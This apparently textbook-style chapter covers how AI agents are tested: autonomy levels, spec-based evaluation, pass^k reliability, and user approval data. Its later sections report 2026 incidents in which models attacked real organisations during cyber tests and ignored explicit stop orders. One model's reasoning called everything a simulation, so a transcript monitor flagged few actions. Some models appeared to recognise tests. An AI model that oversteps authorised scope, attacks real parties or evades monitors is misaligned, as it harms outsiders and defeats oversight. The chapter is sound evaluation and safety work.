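The level is a design decision, separate from the agent's ability. The ordering agent could work at any of the five levels with the same model and tools, so the team has to test it at every level the clerk can select.

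Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level, which they call *assisted evaluation*:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, a standby user starts to help, first by approving or refusing actions, then by giving advice, and so on down the levels.
3. The testers assign the level from the least involvement with which the agent reached the success rate.

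If the threshold is 90%, and the ordering agent completes 60% of orders alone and 94% with the clerk's approvals, it is at level 4. But the agent may stop either because its designers made it wait for approval, which is a safeguard, or because it gets stuck, which is a weakness. The procedure also does not test whether the agent respects a refusal, so the team should add runs in which the clerk says no, or does not answer for an hour, and check that no order goes out.

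*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. Agents at low levels still need tests with people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey that compares several schemes, warns of over-reliance even on agents at level 1 of an earlier scale.

### Tests from behaviour documents

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned three such documents into tests. For each rule, a language model generated situations in which the rule mattered and prompts for them, using scores from a judge model to guide the search. The team kept 20 prompts per rule and checked a small sample by hand. The models under test then answered the prompts, and a judge model assessed whether each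 answer followed the rule.

The team tested 16 models from six developers. It deliberately set a low standard for its main measure: each developer's models should follow that developer's rules, as judged by the developer's own model.

| Developer | Rules | Prompts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 82% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 76% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64% |

These scores do not estimate how often the models break rules in ordinary use, because the team chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier dialogue system, which may partly explain Google's low score. All the models tested are now out of date, so the method matters more than the ranking.

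The judges also exposed a badly worded rule. OpenAI's document told models to help prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Judges therefore failed answers that explained how to give CPR to somebody who needed it. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording, since those answers served the rule's purpose. As with the A320's landing criteria, a test based on the specification could only repeat its mistake.

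### Disagreement as a sign of a bad rule

A formal tool such as FRET can prove that two requirements conflict, but not when they are written as several thousand words of ordinary English. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement between models as a substitute. If developers train several models on the same document and the models answer a question very differently, the document may be unclear on that point.

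The team took 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% of IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

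The team measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values produced the larger deviation. They counted 1.5 or more as high, and two models that score 1 and 4 have a standard deviation of exactly 1.5. Of roughly 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

The team then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's document. All five broke the rules in 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them, and the team did find principles that contradicted each other when it read such cases. The figures alone do not prove a contradiction, since five models can also break a clear rule.

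The document also had gaps. On some requests, the models followed very different strategies and all passed, so the rules gave no reason to prefer one answer over another.

The 9.7% also depends heavily on the grading. Three judge models voted on each answer, and any two agreed only about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. If a single failing vote had been enough to fail an answer, the figure would have been 49.4%. A team that uses model judges should therefore fix the voting rule before the test and have people score a sample of the same answers. It can also use the judges' disagreements to find ambiguous wording, as Zhang and colleagues did.

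*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to look for inconsistencies in model specifications, and cites a set of tests that OpenAI has published for its own Model Spec.

### Succeeding every time

An agent can handle a request correctly one time and wrongly the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and users phrase things differently. Tau-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks from the company Sierra, measures this inconsistency. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes the benchmark's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, the agent has to follow a written company policy, and each task has a single correct outcome.

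The benchmark's measure *pass^k* is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds independently 90% of the time, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The better-known pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the *k* attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a user can try eight solutions and keep the best, but not issuing refunds, where the customer can't choose among attempts and a failed one may send the money to the wrong account.

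Testers estimate pass^k by running each task more than *k* times. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no failure:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Ten attempts contain 45 groups of eight. If one attempt fails, only nine of those groups exclude it, so the task scores 9/45 = 20%. The benchmark then averages the scores over all tasks.

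The measure can also distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at every task, so its pass^8 is 43%. Another always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. The depot could use the second agent safely by giving the tenth kind of task to the clerk, whereas the clerk would have to check everything the first agent did.

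Under the zero-failure rule, eight successes at a task are still too few to rule out rare failures.

### When the user also has to act

In tau-bench, only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) gives the simulated user tools too. In its telecom tasks, for example, the agent might change an account setting while the customer has to restart the phone.

Testers first let the agent operate everything itself, then give some of the controls to the user. An agent that succeeds only when working alone can solve the problem but cannot guide someone else through it. Barres and Dong found that agents performed significantly worse when users had some of the controls.

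Agents have improved quickly since then. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its GPT-5.2 model solved 98.7% of the telecom tasks. At that rate, an agent that handles eight independent problems would still fail at least one about 10% of the time. But with so few failures, the benchmark is of little use for comparing good agents.

Real users are also harder to work with than this simulated one, whose tools and visible surroundings limit what it can do and say. A real customer may claim to have restarted the phone without doing so. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) adds expert and novice users, as well as spoken conversations. For the ordering agent, a tester could simulate a clerk who confirms a part number without looking at the part, and check whether the agent asks for a photograph before it places an expensive order.

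### What users approve

Simulated users cannot show how much people come to trust an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, examines records of real use, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can let it proceed without asking.

New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. The agent stopped to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it, according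 to *Claude Code Auto Mode*.

Such a change could reflect well-calibrated trust, but the records don't establish that, because they show how often users interrupted without showing how many harmful actions they missed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's copy of the study's text, acknowledges that part of the shift may also come from people adjusting the settings to their taste. People who distrusted the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

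A high approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a user refuses 70. Those 70 could include all 20 dangerous requests or none, so the user could have approved anywhere from 0 to 100% of the dangerous ones. To measure that share, testers could plant dangerous requests in a copy of the system where they can do no harm, as with the supply vehicle's wrong paths.

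Developers have responded by asking users less often. Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own agent, uses an automatic classifier to review actions that need judgement. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. Fewer interruptions give users less reason to click "approve" out of habit, but most of the decisions now depend on the classifier, so it needs its own tests for wrongly allowing and wrongly blocking actions.

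### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was given a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a piece of data from a practice target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to act on.

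Based on the models' written reasoning, Anthropic at first concluded that they had mistaken the real systems they attacked for part of the simulation. It later withdrew that conclusion as too strong, after researchers had restarted the most serious run, by Claude Mythos 5, from various points and added evidence that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as in scope because it shared the fictional target's name. It went ahead much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

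The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI found no resulting harm, partly because a maintainer of one of the targeted software projects rejected the agent's code.

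Here the internet connection was deliberate, since AISI wanted to measure what the models could do with an attacker's usual resources. But some of the instructions were wrong, and led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its limits. An impossible requirement may push an agent towards forbidden solutions, but it does not fully explain the incident, because some agents crossed the limits even with correct instructions.

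### What an agent says and what it does

A tester might hope to save effort by asking the agent what it would do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the July run and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, uninvolved person. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it direct questions.

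As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Testers therefore have to observe how a model behaves, just as they have to observe operators rather than rely on trust questionnaires.

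The same team built 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also wrote far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the improvement came from better behaviour or from better recognition of tests.

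GPT-6 Astra's result may instead overstate how badly it would behave in a real network, because in 89% of runs it correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated. The researchers still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because models have also described real surroundings as simulated.

Anthropic ran its own replication, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs and two newer models did so in about a third. It cautions that these rates depend on the automated auditor, a language model that simulates the tested model's surroundings and tries to provoke bad behaviour. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compares auditors given the same instructions but different supporting material, such as a real codebase or earlier transcripts, and finds that the results can depend on that material. A test report should therefore name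 the auditor and the material it was given, as it would name the version of a simulator.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. When Anthropic replayed the incident through it, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning described everything as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A safeguard that depends on the agent's own account of events can fail along with the agent, just as mud on a shared sensor can disable both a system and its safeguard. The team should therefore test the monitor both with and without that account.

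### Isolation as a requirement

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the environment was real or simulated. In the incidents, nobody had verified that the statement "you have no internet access" was true of the test environment. TechSpot reports that the environment was not isolated because of a misunderstanding involving Anthropic.

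The test environment therefore needs requirements and tests of its own. A team could start with these, in which the time limit is invented:

| Requirement for the test environment | Check before the runs | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No traffic shall reach an address outside an approved list | A script inside tries to contact a harmless server that the team owns outside, and the server records nothing | Anthropic's tests had an open connection that the instructions denied |
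| The instructions shall name the systems on which the agent may act | Somebody who did not write the test reads them and lists the permitted systems correctly | Anthropic's instructions named none |
| The task shall have a solution within those systems | A person completes it by the intended route | Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that it had none |
| Staff shall be able to stop a run within one minute of a forbidden action | The team stages a harmless forbidden action and times the response | AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic only afterwards |

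The first check can pass without testing anything, because a broken script also leaves the server with nothing to record. The team should first open the connection and confirm that the server records the attempt, then close it and run the check again. It should repeat both steps after every change to the environment, and keep a traffic log that the agent cannot alter.

Clear instructions help, but they cannot replace the barrier, because Mythos 5 sometimes continued despite an explicit order to stop. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing its test designs (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*,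 2026).

A sealed environment is easier for a model to recognise as a test. A team can reduce this problem by copying the websites and software that the agent needs into the environment, or by using a filter that allows access to a short list of real sites and blocks everything else. For the ordering agent, the team could copy three suppliers' websites, connect them to a payment system that moves no money, and let the clerk use the agent there for a week before it can spend real money.
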